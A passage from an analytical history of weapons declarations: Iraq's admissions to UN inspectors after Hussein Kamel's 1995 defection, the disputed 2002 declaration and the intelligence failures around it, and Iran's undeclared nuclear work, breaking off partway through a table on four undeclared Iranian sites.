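UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes this admission to its investigations and "irrefutable evidence". The evidence mattered, but the admission was also, at least in part, a bargaining move. In May, Aziz had told Ekeus that Iraq would discuss the biological programme in late June if it saw progress towards lifting UN sanctions. UNSCOM's June report was fairly favourable on missiles and chemical weapons, and Iraq confessed within a fortnight. It admitted about as much as UNSCOM could already demonstrate.

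In late July UNSCOM experts reviewed a draft of the new declaration and advised Iraq not to submit it. They suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for production and growth media to make the missing tonnes appear accounted for. On 4 August Iraq submitted it anyway as its "full, final and complete disclosure", again denying weaponisation. It also threatened to end cooperation if the Security Council had made no progress on sanctions by the end of the month.

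### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

On 7 August Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had spent long periods running the programmes Iraq was hiding. Within a week the government dropped its ultimatum and invited Ekeus back, saying that Kamel had concealed important information without senior leaders' knowledge.

On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made thirteen days earlier. It now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax and aflatoxin (a mould poison that causes liver cancer) and had deployed them in January 1991. In the following days it said it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq also admitted making engines for Scud-type missiles.

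The defection had its greatest effect before Kamel told the inspectors anything, because the Iraqi government had to assume that he would tell them everything. Ekeus did not meet him until 22 August, in Amman.

UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) says that Iraq's disclosures on biological weapons and the nerve agent VX confirmed what UNSCOM had believed "for a considerable time". That is fair for the biological programme but somewhat overstates what UNSCOM knew about the rest. In June 1995 it had told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes. By 1999 it acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years.

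UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), the record of the Amman meeting, also shows how much the inspectors already knew. Ekeus told Kamel that Iraq had filled bombs with biological agents in December 1990 and suggested a figure of 25 warheads, and Kamel agreed. Kamel added more about concealment. Iraq had described its centrifuge project in detail but claimed that the design work took place at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre. Kamel confirmed that the real centre was at Rashdiyah, on a site that had belonged to the agriculture ministry, and said that officials had named Tuwaitha to divert attention.

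Kamel said that "nothing remained" when asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents. He said that no missiles were left either, though Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making more. Asia Times' *selective reading and choice friends* (2003) quotes him as saying that he personally ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons.

Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone deserved more weight than one man's word normally would, but nobody could verify it from the records inspectors had. He was vague about dates, saying that the destruction of biological weapons had followed the inspectors' visits and a moment later that it had happened before they came. He also had an interest in presenting himself as the man who had disarmed Iraq. But he volunteered information that hurt the government, which a witness trying to protect Iraq would hardly have done. He said that the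 Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers, and that Iraq had put VX into bombs at the end of the war with Iran, which Iraq denied. UNSCOM later identified remains of all ten imported combat launchers, so either he was wrong about the hidden pair or someone destroyed them afterwards.

### The documents in the chicken house

On 20 August, as he was about to leave Baghdad, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document. Shortly afterwards, an Iraqi general asked him to stop at a farm that the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes holding more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks and missile parts.

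Iraq had claimed for years that it destroyed all such records in 1991. It now admitted that a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites in the summer of 1991 to pack up their important documents and give them to the security services. UNSCOM doubted that the boxes held everything, because they contained nothing from the defence ministry's archives or the headquarters of the agency that ran weapons production.

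Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme. According to United Nations (1995), Iraqi officials had until recently explained the lack of centrifuge documents by saying that another organisation must have handled them separately. Iraq now also acknowledged a crash project, begun after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. The IAEA had known about the fuel but not about the plan to use it. It found that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel, but concluded that the project could have shortened Iraq's path to a weapon.

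The chemical papers contradicted a declaration Iraq had made five months earlier, in March 1995. Iraq had said that it made VX only in the laboratory, between April 1987 and September 1988, and gave up because the product was unstable. The papers showed that work had run from at least May 1985 until December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, an ingredient it used only for VX, which was enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent. Its eventual declaration gave a total of 3.9 tonnes of VX. Iraqi officials said that the batches had failed and that the 1988 product had lost all its purity within a month. That may be true, since Iraq could have had the ingredients for 90 tonnes without making that much, but it could not document what it had done in 1990.

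When Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, it also had to change its chemical declarations. It had previously declared its germ-filled bombs and warheads as chemical weapons, and once it reclassified them as biological, its chemical account no longer balanced.

Iraq then had to rewrite its declarations in all three fields. It submitted missile declarations in November 1995 and June 1996. Days after the second, it submitted a 622-page biological declaration, which it revised in September 1997. International experts repeatedly examined the biological declarations and found them incomplete or impossible to verify. Iraqi officials complained that UNSCOM had encouraged them to submit drafts for comment and then counted those drafts as false declarations.

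### Who had to prove what?

By 1998 Iraq's main complaint was that nothing it did would end the process. The foreign minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf, told Security Council members in June that UNSCOM would not treat its outstanding questions as a finite list, while sanctions hurt 22 million people. His colleagues said that once UNSCOM had accounted for missile engines and launchers, it asked about warheads, then propellant, then locally made components. They also said it had named seven outstanding chemical issues in February 1997, resolved five, then added two more. A special UNSCOM section had spent two years looking for hidden weapons at ministries, military bases and presidential sites, and by Iraq's account had found none.

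Al-Sahaf and colleagues quote UNSCOM's answer in its April 1998 report. If inspectors gave Iraq a finite list, UNSCOM argued, Iraq could satisfy the list and keep quiet about anything UNSCOM had not thought to include. The resolutions instead required that Iraq "should submit its truth for verification by the Commission". UNSCOM also pointed to papers inspectors found in March 1998, which showed that Iraqi officials were still hiding missile documents in 1993.

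That August Iraq went further, demanding that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most basic information, and reversing the burden of proof would invite serious error. At talks in Baghdad on 3 August, Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, asked Aziz for specific records, including the 1991 order on what to destroy and what to keep. According to the transcript *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, Butler reminded Aziz that Iraq had long denied the purpose of al Hakam, and that Aziz had said he personally ordered the denial. Aziz's statement is hard to reconcile with Iraq's claim that Kamel had hidden things without the leadership's knowledge.

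UNSCOM was right to put the burden of proof on Iraq, because a government that has forged papers and denied having half a million pages of records cannot expect anyone to accept that the rest are lost. But the standard had become close to impossible to meet, as Iraq argued. If Iraq really had no more documents, it could not comply. UNSCOM had written in June 1995 that a verified account of every element was "beyond the realm of possibility", partly because of Iraq's wars and partly because Iraq had destroyed so much.

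### What remained open in January 1999

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The following month Butler sent the Security Council a list of the priority issues that remained.

| Item | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional missile warheads | Destroyed in 1991 | The fate of about 50, which left no remains |
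| Missile propellant | Over 500 tonnes destroyed in 1991 | The quantity |
| Iraqi-built missiles | Seven destroyed in 1991 | Whether this happened |
| Shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent | 550 lost after the Gulf War | What became of them |
| R-400 aerial bombs | More than 1,000 destroyed | The fate of about 500 |
| VX | 3.9 tonnes made, none put in weapons | Production in 1990 and use in weapons |
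| Biological weapons | All destroyed in 1991 | The size and scope of the whole programme |

These items were unaccounted for, but UNSCOM did not claim that they still existed. Poor records may explain some of the discrepancies. Iraq itself raised the question of the 550 mustard shells in December 1995, when it gave UNSCOM documents showing that it had owned more shells than it had declared. It blamed wartime bombing for the missing shells and said that any surviving mustard would have decayed. But inspectors recovered a dozen similar shells, and the mustard inside was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

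Other evidence suggested that Iraq had made false statements. Iraq said it had never put chemical agents in the special warheads it destroyed, yet laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, particularly VX, on the fragments. UNSCOM could account for at least 43 of these 45 warheads, so the dispute was mostly over what they had held. There was also evidence that Iraq had kept some biological warheads after July 1991, when it claimed to have destroyed them.

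In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s that could have invalidated the entire accounting of Iraq's chemical weapons. It indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared, which would have left it with that many more in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and had not returned it when UNSCOM wrote its report.

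UNSCOM did not try to balance the biological weapons Iraq had made against those it had destroyed, because it had no reliable figure for either. New inspectors did not arrive until November 2002, a few days before Iraq submitted another declaration.

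## Why was Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration judged false?

The UN Security Council ordered the new declaration in resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The Council found that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a "final opportunity to comply". It sent in inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, and gave Iraq 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". The declaration had to cover Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, its missiles and drones, and any work in those fields that it claimed was civilian.

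The resolution, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), also defined a further material breach as "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" with the resolution. Read literally, this made a false statement or omission a breach only if Iraq also failed to cooperate. But the summary at the top of the press release left out the second condition and treated any false statement or omission as a breach.

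Governments also disagreed about what should follow a breach. France said the resolution had removed any "automaticity" in the use of force, and China and Russia said only the inspectors had the authority to report violations. The American representative said nothing in the text stopped a state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.

### Twelve thousand pages, mostly old

Iraq delivered the declaration on 7 December. Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration* gives its length as 11,807 pages plus several CD-ROMs, with at least 4,000 pages in Arabic and about 2,400 on the nuclear programme. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, put the main part at about 3,000 pages, according to UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready* (2002).

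Iraq's central claim was that it had no weapons of mass destruction when inspectors left at the end of 1998 and had not designed, bought, made or stored any since.

Most of the declaration's supporting material dated from the 1990s. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, told the Council on 19 December that the biological part was essentially a reorganised version of the September 1997 declaration. The chemical and missile parts followed the 1996 declarations, with later updates. Iraq had therefore resubmitted much the same accounts that UNSCOM could not verify.

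Some of the declaration was new. Iraq explained further what had happened to the ingredients for its chemical agents and described several missile projects begun since 1998. It also disclosed that it had repaired chemical equipment destroyed under UNSCOM supervision, and that a civilian chlorine plant was using it. Separately, Iraq handed over the air force document on chemical munitions that its officials had taken from an inspector in 1998. But the declaration left out a table of additional growth media imports that Iraq had given to a UN panel in February 1999, and Blix wanted to know why.

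Blix was disappointed by how little in the declaration was new, but the repetition was ambiguous evidence. A government might resubmit its old accounts whether it was hiding weapons or had already told inspectors nearly everything it could document.

### The American and British case

On the morning of Blix's briefing, RFE/RL (2002) reported that the United States and Britain had already criticised the declaration for omissions and other "problems". US secretary of state Colin Powell said later that day that the omissions amounted to another material breach. The Guardian's *No New Information in Iraqi Dossier* (2002) noted that Blix had stopped short of calling the declaration a breach. In March 2003 the British government told Parliament that Iraq remained in material breach.

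Part of the American and British case was hard to dispute. Iraq had not answered the questions about VX, anthrax, mustard shells and missile warheads that UNSCOM left open in 1999. The inspectors reported several times that Iraq gave them prompt access but little evidence of disarmament. The Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote in March that Security Council members seemed to agree that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully. They disagreed on whether to continue inspections or go to war.

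The more serious charge was that Iraq had omitted entire weapons programmes. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies had jointly assessed, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them. They also believed that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, probably had stockpiles of up to 500 tonnes, and was developing drones probably intended to spread germs. None of this appeared in the declaration. If the estimate was right, the declaration was a lie on its main point. Most of the other complaints were about missing evidence for what Iraq had made, lost or destroyed in 1991 or earlier.

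### What the inspectors were prepared to say

Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statements. Most issues remained open because Iraq had not supplied supporting evidence, though in a few cases UNMOVIC had information that seemed to contradict Iraq's account. In a speech on 14 February 2003, reproduced by the National Security Archive, he said that Iraq should present the missing items for destruction if they existed, or credible evidence that they did not. He acknowledged that many intelligence services were convinced that the weapons existed, but said inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine.

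UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council* (2002) reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, also found that the declaration left questions unanswered. But ElBaradei had a better starting point, because the IAEA (2003) held that no nuclear disarmament issues had remained unresolved in December 1998. His inspectors therefore mainly had to check whether Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme since then. On 7 March 2003 he told the Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that it had.

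UNMOVIC had a much longer list. Its working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, dated 6 March 2003, sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do to settle each one. UNMOVIC's staff hoped this would protect Iraq from the shifting demands it had complained about in 1998.

UNMOVIC reported that its inspections had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity from the years without inspectors. It had checked reports of underground factories, in some cases with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of special interest. But it had found some omissions. Iraq had not declared a drone with a wingspan of 7.45 metres. It had not properly identified the suppliers of almost 500 missile-related imports, often writing that foreign goods came from the "local market". Iraq had also named fewer than 132 specialists from its entire former chemical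 weapons programme, although UNMOVIC's databases had more than 325 names for a single site.

UNMOVIC's most alarming judgment, that Iraq had probably made more anthrax than it declared, depended on a chain of inferences. Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres by the end of 1990. UNMOVIC had information it considered credible that Iraq's total stock of biological agents during the Gulf War was 7,000 litres larger than declared. It thought the extra agent was probably anthrax because Iraq had planned to fill twelve aircraft spray tanks, which together would have needed more than 24,000 litres. Two plants could have made 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991 with about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kg lost or stolen.

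UNMOVIC also believed that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had been stored during the war at sites away from al Hakam, the main biological plant. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its remaining stock at al Hakam in July and August 1991, when it was expecting inspectors there. UNMOVIC thought it improbable that anyone would have brought anthrax back to the plant while inspectors were expected. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that this anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

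That conclusion went too far. The evidence gave good reason to doubt that Iraq had destroyed the anthrax at al Hakam that summer, but workers could have poured it away somewhere else, and an official afraid to admit where would have left the same gap in the records. UNMOVIC itself acknowledged that Iraq might have destroyed the agent later than it had declared. It was more careful about botulinum toxin, judging that any Iraq had kept would have lost most or all of its potency by 2003.

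Iraq's missiles were different because inspectors could examine them. Iraq had declared that its new Al Samoud missile exceeded the 150 km limit in 13 flight tests, once reaching 183 km, but it maintained that the project was permitted. UNMOVIC asked a panel of missile experts, who concluded in February that the version in service, the Al Samoud 2, could exceed the limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision on 1 March.

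### What the Iraq Survey Group found

American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,200 experts from the two countries, then searched for the weapons and published its main findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). The WMD Commission's *Case Study* later compared these findings with the American estimate. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission, often called Robb-Silberman after its chairmen, to investigate the intelligence failure.

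| Subject | Iraq's position in 2002 | Finding after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No programme | No attempt to rebuild after 1991, when enrichment work essentially ended |
| Chemical weapons | No stocks or production | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991, and no credible sign of later production |
| Biological weapons | No stocks or production | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile plants |
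| Aluminium tubes | For 81 mm rockets | Rockets are the best explanation |
| Missiles | New projects permitted, despite tests beyond 150 km | Iraq had deployed missiles that exceeded the limit |
| Intelligence service laboratories | Not declared | A covert network tested chemicals and poisons from 1991 to 2003 |

Iraq's declaration was therefore right on the most important question. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no nuclear weapons programme, and it had not resumed making any of these weapons.

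Iraq's declaration was not the full and complete one that the Security Council had demanded. It omitted the intelligence service's laboratories. The survey group found no evidence that scientists there had made chemical or biological weapons agents, but its sources said that one department had planned to make mustard and the nerve agent sarin. The programme had also tested substances on people. Postwar investigators also found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, though none had reached production. The omission of suppliers, names and a drone was less serious, and the declaration probably understated Iraq's past anthrax production.

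Even the statement that no chemical weapons remained was not literally true. The survey group reported a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and, according to the Iraq Inquiry (the British investigation led by Sir John Chilcot), expected others to turn up. It judged that these degraded weapons, left over from before 1991, posed no significant military threat. Iraq's government may not have known about them.

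The survey group could not examine every ammunition depot, and looters or Iraqi officials had emptied many of the intelligence service's sites before the group arrived. The group judged that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months, and concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to escape sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes. That made Iraq a long-term danger, but Iraq did not have to include Saddam's intentions in a declaration of existing programmes.

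### How the missing items became an arsenal

American analysts had little reliable information from inside Iraq after 1998. The WMD Commission found that they relied instead on Iraq's history: its use of chemical weapons, its successful concealment, and its failure to account for stocks it had once declared. They inferred that Iraq probably still had hidden weapons. The commission considered this hypothesis reasonable, but found that it "hardened into a presumption" and that analysts then required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons.

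Items that were merely unaccounted for thus became part of an assumed arsenal, although some would have been useless even if they still existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, suggested that the agencies had failed to allow for how much Iraq's known weapons and agents had deteriorated since 1991.

The aluminium tubes show how the presumption affected new evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength tubes, which most American agencies thought were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they matched the material and dimensions of tubes in a conventional rocket it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called this explanation a "cover story" because Iraq was known to be good at hiding its nuclear work.

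The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi known to intelligence officers as Curveball, who was in the care of the German intelligence service. The commission concluded that he had made his story up. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA never had direct contact with him. The Germans refused to vouch for his information or release the original transcripts. The only American who had seen him, a defence intelligence official, had doubts. CIA officers were arguing about Curveball in the week before Powell described Iraq's weapons to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, but nobody told Powell about their doubts.

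UNMOVIC received reports about mobile plants from several governments and found them "reasonably consistent". The reports would also have agreed if several governments were passing on what Curveball had told the Germans, but the inspectors could not tell whether this was so because they had no direct access to the sources.

Chilcot said when he published his report in 2016 that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the government's assessments, had never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes. He also said that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. The WMD Commission found no political pressure on American analysts, but this finding relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts.

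The CIA reviewed its own reasoning in a secret January 2006 paper, "Misreading Intentions". The National Security Archive (2012) obtained a censored copy. The reviewers thought Iraq had changed course in 1995, when Hussein Kamel's defection made further large-scale deception seem hopeless. *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), which introduced the published document, quotes their view that Iraq's statements by the end of that year were "for the most part, accurate".

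Analysts had missed the change because they had learned to expect "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq lied until inspectors caught it and then admitted as little as it could. In passages quoted by Time, the reviewers wrote that Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness had seemed to confirm that it could hide evidence. When Iraq handed over documents it had denied having, it also proved that it had lied. The reviewers thought analysts should have asked what else a paranoid dictatorship might want to protect, such as its reputation and security.

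### Why finding nothing changed so few minds

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how an observer could remain confident that Iraq was hiding weapons while inspectors kept finding none. Suppose that, because of Iraq's record of lying, the observer starts out 90 per cent sure that it has hidden weapons, or odds of 9 to 1. She also thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that a round of inspections would miss them 80 per cent of the time. If there are no weapons, inspectors will certainly find none.

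Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, tells her to multiply her odds by a ratio. The top of the ratio is the chance of finding nothing if there are weapons, and the bottom is the chance of finding nothing if there are not:

new odds = 9 × (0.8 / 1) = 7.2

Odds of 7.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 88 per cent, so the clean inspection has barely changed her estimate. The table compares her with three other observers.

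| Initial belief in hidden weapons | Chance that a round misses them | Belief after one clean round | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88% | 82% |
| 90% | 20% | 64% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 44% | 34% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% | 1% |

An observer who starts out equally suspicious but expects inspectors to find most hidden weapons would have little suspicion left after three rounds that found nothing. The observer who expects inspectors to fail would need ten such rounds before she thought Iraq was probably disarmed. The calculation also assumes that each round has an independent chance of finding weapons. If inspectors keep missing the same buried container for the same reason, later rounds should change her mind even less.

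Her arithmetic is correct, but whether she is right to remain so confident depends on where she got the 80 per cent. That figure may even be too low for a few flasks of bacteria, but it is harder to defend for hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent, or for a factory at an address that an intelligence service has given to the inspectors. Before the war, American analysts judged that the Musayyib ammunition depot had the strongest link to chemical weapons storage of any site. The survey group investigated it thoroughly afterwards and found no chemical weapons activity.

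Some analysts also mistakenly treated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as another sign of deception. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so under Bayes' rule the claim had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have left the odds unchanged.

### Would more time have helped?

The inspectors had been back for less than four months when the war began. In a speech on 7 March, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*, Blix said that Iraq's cooperation had accelerated since late January. He estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years, even if Iraq cooperated actively. The Iraq Inquiry records that he called the destruction of the Al Samoud 2 missiles a "substantial measure of disarmament", the first since the mid-1990s.

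Britain and the United States thought Iraq had already had its final opportunity. In a draft resolution quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, they and Spain proposed to give Iraq until 17 March to satisfy the Council that it was cooperating fully and handing over all its banned weapons and all information about past destruction. Iraq could have met some of these demands, but it could not hand over stockpiles it did not have. The Council never voted on the draft.

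More time would probably have corrected the nuclear part of the American estimate. ElBaradei's inspectors had clear records of the old programme, could examine the tubes and the likely sites, and had already reached the right answer before the war. Inspectors could also have gone on checking the sites where intelligence services said Iraq kept weapons. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to a CNN transcript (2003). Each failed tip should have made governments trust their sources less.

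Inspectors would have been much less likely to resolve the questions about Iraq's old biological and chemical weapons. Iraq proposed using advanced technology to examine the site where it said it had destroyed its biological agents, but UNMOVIC was not sure this would settle anything. Many of the other records were missing or had never existed. The WMD Commission thought the intelligence agencies should have done much better, but it accepted that doubts would have lingered even if they had recruited one of Saddam's closest advisers. With the anthrax still unexplained, a government determined to believe that Iraq was concealing weapons could have kept believing it.

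The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) presents the survey group's findings as confirming Blix's February 2003 assessment that there was no evidence of remaining weapons. That gives the inspectors slightly too much credit, because Blix had not ruled out hidden weapons and his staff still presumed in March that the anthrax had survived. But the inspectors had published their reasons and told Iraq what evidence might change their minds, so they could have revised that judgment if the evidence had appeared.

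## What did Iran leave out of its nuclear declarations?

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building a large underground nuclear complex at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use instead of ordinary water. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked Iran about the reports in September and visited in February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot uranium enrichment plant, where workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings. They were also building a commercial plant there for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

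### When did Iran have to declare a new plant?

Keeping Natanz secret was not necessarily a breach. From 1976, Iran's detailed arrangements with the IAEA required it to send design information on a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked states to send this information as soon as they decide to build, a rule now known as modified Code 3.1. Iran accepted the rule only on 26 February 2003, days after ElBaradei's visit, according to the IAEA's June 2003 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

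Iran fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003. Under the old rule, design information was due 180 days earlier, in late December 2002. Iran supplied preliminary information only in May 2003, so it seems to have been more than four months late even under that rule, though the IAEA did not include this among Iran's failures. The commercial plant was years from receiving uranium, so its design information was not yet due under the old rule. Iran never had to declare the Arak plant, because heavy water plants are not nuclear facilities under its safeguards agreement.

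The dispute over timing resumed in 2007, when Iran said it was returning to the older 180-day rule. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about Fordow, an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain near Qom. Iran calls the newer rule voluntary and stopped applying it again in February 2021. The IAEA calls it a legal obligation and has the better argument, because Iran accepted the rule in writing and the two sides can change their arrangements only by agreement.

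The clearest Iranian breach known in early 2003 dated from 1991, when Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. It admitted this only after the supplier had confirmed the sale. Iran said it had not needed to report the import because the total was below one "effective kilogram", a unit in which ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one. The IAEA replied that Iran had to report the import in any case, because the threshold only determined whether it had to give notice in advance.

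### The "full" declaration of October 2003

Iran admitted making centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, but denied ever putting uranium in a centrifuge. It said it had tested its designs with simulations and in a vacuum. The IAEA's centrifuge experts doubted that anyone could have reached the stage they saw at Natanz without testing the machines with gas.

In March 2003, Iranian officials kept inspectors out of one building at the workshop, saying it was a storeroom and they had no keys. They allowed swipe sampling only in August, after considerable alterations to the premises. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared.

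On 16 October 2003, Hassan Rouhani, Iran's lead negotiator, promised ElBaradei a full disclosure within a week. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye Electric and running a laser enrichment programme. It also admitted irradiating uranium in a research reactor and separating a little plutonium from it between 1988 and 1992. The IAEA's November report of the same title shows how far Iran's account had changed over the year.

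| Subject | Iran's earlier account | Iran's account by November 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 kg of uranium gas missing from two cylinders | The valves had leaked | Used in centrifuge tests |
| Start of the centrifuge programme | 1997, from published literature | 1985, with foreign drawings and about 2,000 imported components |
| Experiments in making uranium gas | None | Secret experiments between 1987 and 1993 |
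| Laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad | Fusion and spectroscopy research | A pilot enrichment plant |
| Centrifuges from Kalaye Electric | Scrapped | Stored elsewhere in Tehran |

In the late 1990s Iran reported that it had lost 13.1 kg of depleted uranium dioxide during processing, but it had secretly used about 7 kg of this in the plutonium experiments and some of the rest to make uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate in the production of centrifuge gas. Since a material balance counts losses as removals, the false report left no discrepancy in Iran's accounts. Inspectors discovered the tetrafluoride work by accident in July 2003, when they found depleted uranium in waste from other experiments.

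The quantities were small, but the IAEA concluded that Iran had concealed its enrichment work for 18 years. It also said it had no evidence so far linking the undeclared work to a nuclear weapons programme.

### The missing P-2 centrifuge

Iran had said that the October letter gave "the full scope of Iranian nuclear activities" and a complete history of its centrifuge research. But all the centrifuge work it disclosed concerned an early design, the P-1. By January 2004 the IAEA, which had talked to former Iranian officials and made enquiries outside Iran, suspected that Iran also had drawings of a more advanced machine, the P-2. Inspectors had also just begun to examine the nuclear programme of Libya, which had obtained much of the same technology from the same suppliers.

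When the IAEA asked, Iran acknowledged it had received drawings of the P-2 centrifuge in 1994. A private company in Tehran later made seven rotors under contract and spun some of them, though its owner said it used no uranium. Iranian officials first said they had left this work out of Iran's declarations because they were short of time. The IAEA's February 2004 report called that explanation "difficult to comprehend", because the P-2 equipment had been moved only months earlier to a company where Iran was also hiding P-1 equipment from inspectors.

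The officials then argued that the letter had not specifically mentioned the P-1 either, although it had described that machine in detail. They also said that the letter was meant only to correct breaches of the safeguards agreement, and that Iran would have to report the P-2 work only under the Additional Protocol. The last two points have some legal force, because the safeguards agreement does not generally require a state to report centrifuge drawings or mechanical tests. But Iran had chosen to call the letter complete even though it left out the P-2 work. In March the Board deplored the omission (IAEA, 2004), while Iran's delegate spoke of "a few shortcomings".

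The letter also had smaller gaps. Inspectors found two instruments for measuring enrichment that the letter had not listed. Iran estimated that it had separated about 200 micrograms of plutonium, but the IAEA calculated that the irradiation Iran described should have produced substantially more.

### Did the particles come from imported parts?

Iran said that it had never enriched uranium above 1.2 per cent with centrifuges, and that the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. If so, the contamination should have followed the imported parts. In February 2004 the IAEA listed three ways in which it did not:

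- Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.
- The types of uranium at Kalaye Electric differed from those at Natanz, although Iran blamed the same imports for both.
- Particles enriched to 36 per cent came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye Electric, and inspectors found only negligible traces of such uranium on imported parts.

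None of this proved that Iran had made the highly enriched uranium, because different batches of imported parts might have carried different dust. The IAEA needed samples from the supplier's side and eventually obtained them. In September 2005 it reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles, though it had not settled the origin of the low-enriched ones.

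Most of the uranium particles that did much to discredit Iran's account of Kalaye Electric therefore probably came from outside Iran. Iran was largely right about their origin, but it had lied about the centrifuge tests.

Swipe samples could also mislead inspectors in Iran's favour. While Iran was still blaming leaking valves for the missing gas, its atomic energy organisation asked inspectors to sample the room where the cylinders had stood, and they found particles of uranium hexafluoride. After Iran admitted that the gas had gone into centrifuges, the IAEA asked how those particles had got there.

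### The archive and the four undeclared places

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme. That year the IAEA issued what it called a final assessment of Iran's past work relevant to nuclear weapons, and the agency's Board then closed its consideration of the subject. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files about that work. Later that year Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear equipment at Turquzabad, on the edge of the city.

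The IAEA asked Iran about four undeclared places in 2019 and 2020. Inspectors visited three of them and, according to the IAEA (2025), found man-made uranium particles at all three. At the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, the buildings and ground had long since been cleared.

In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment, and on 31 May 2025 it received the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran replied point by point three days later in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

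| Place | IAEA's assessment | Iran's account | Inspectors' samples, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Undeclared use of natural uranium metal | The IAEA closed the matter in 2004, and the city took the land for a road | None |
| Varamin | Undeclared pilot plant, 1999–2003 | Sodium sulphate extraction, ended in 2004 | Uranium particles |
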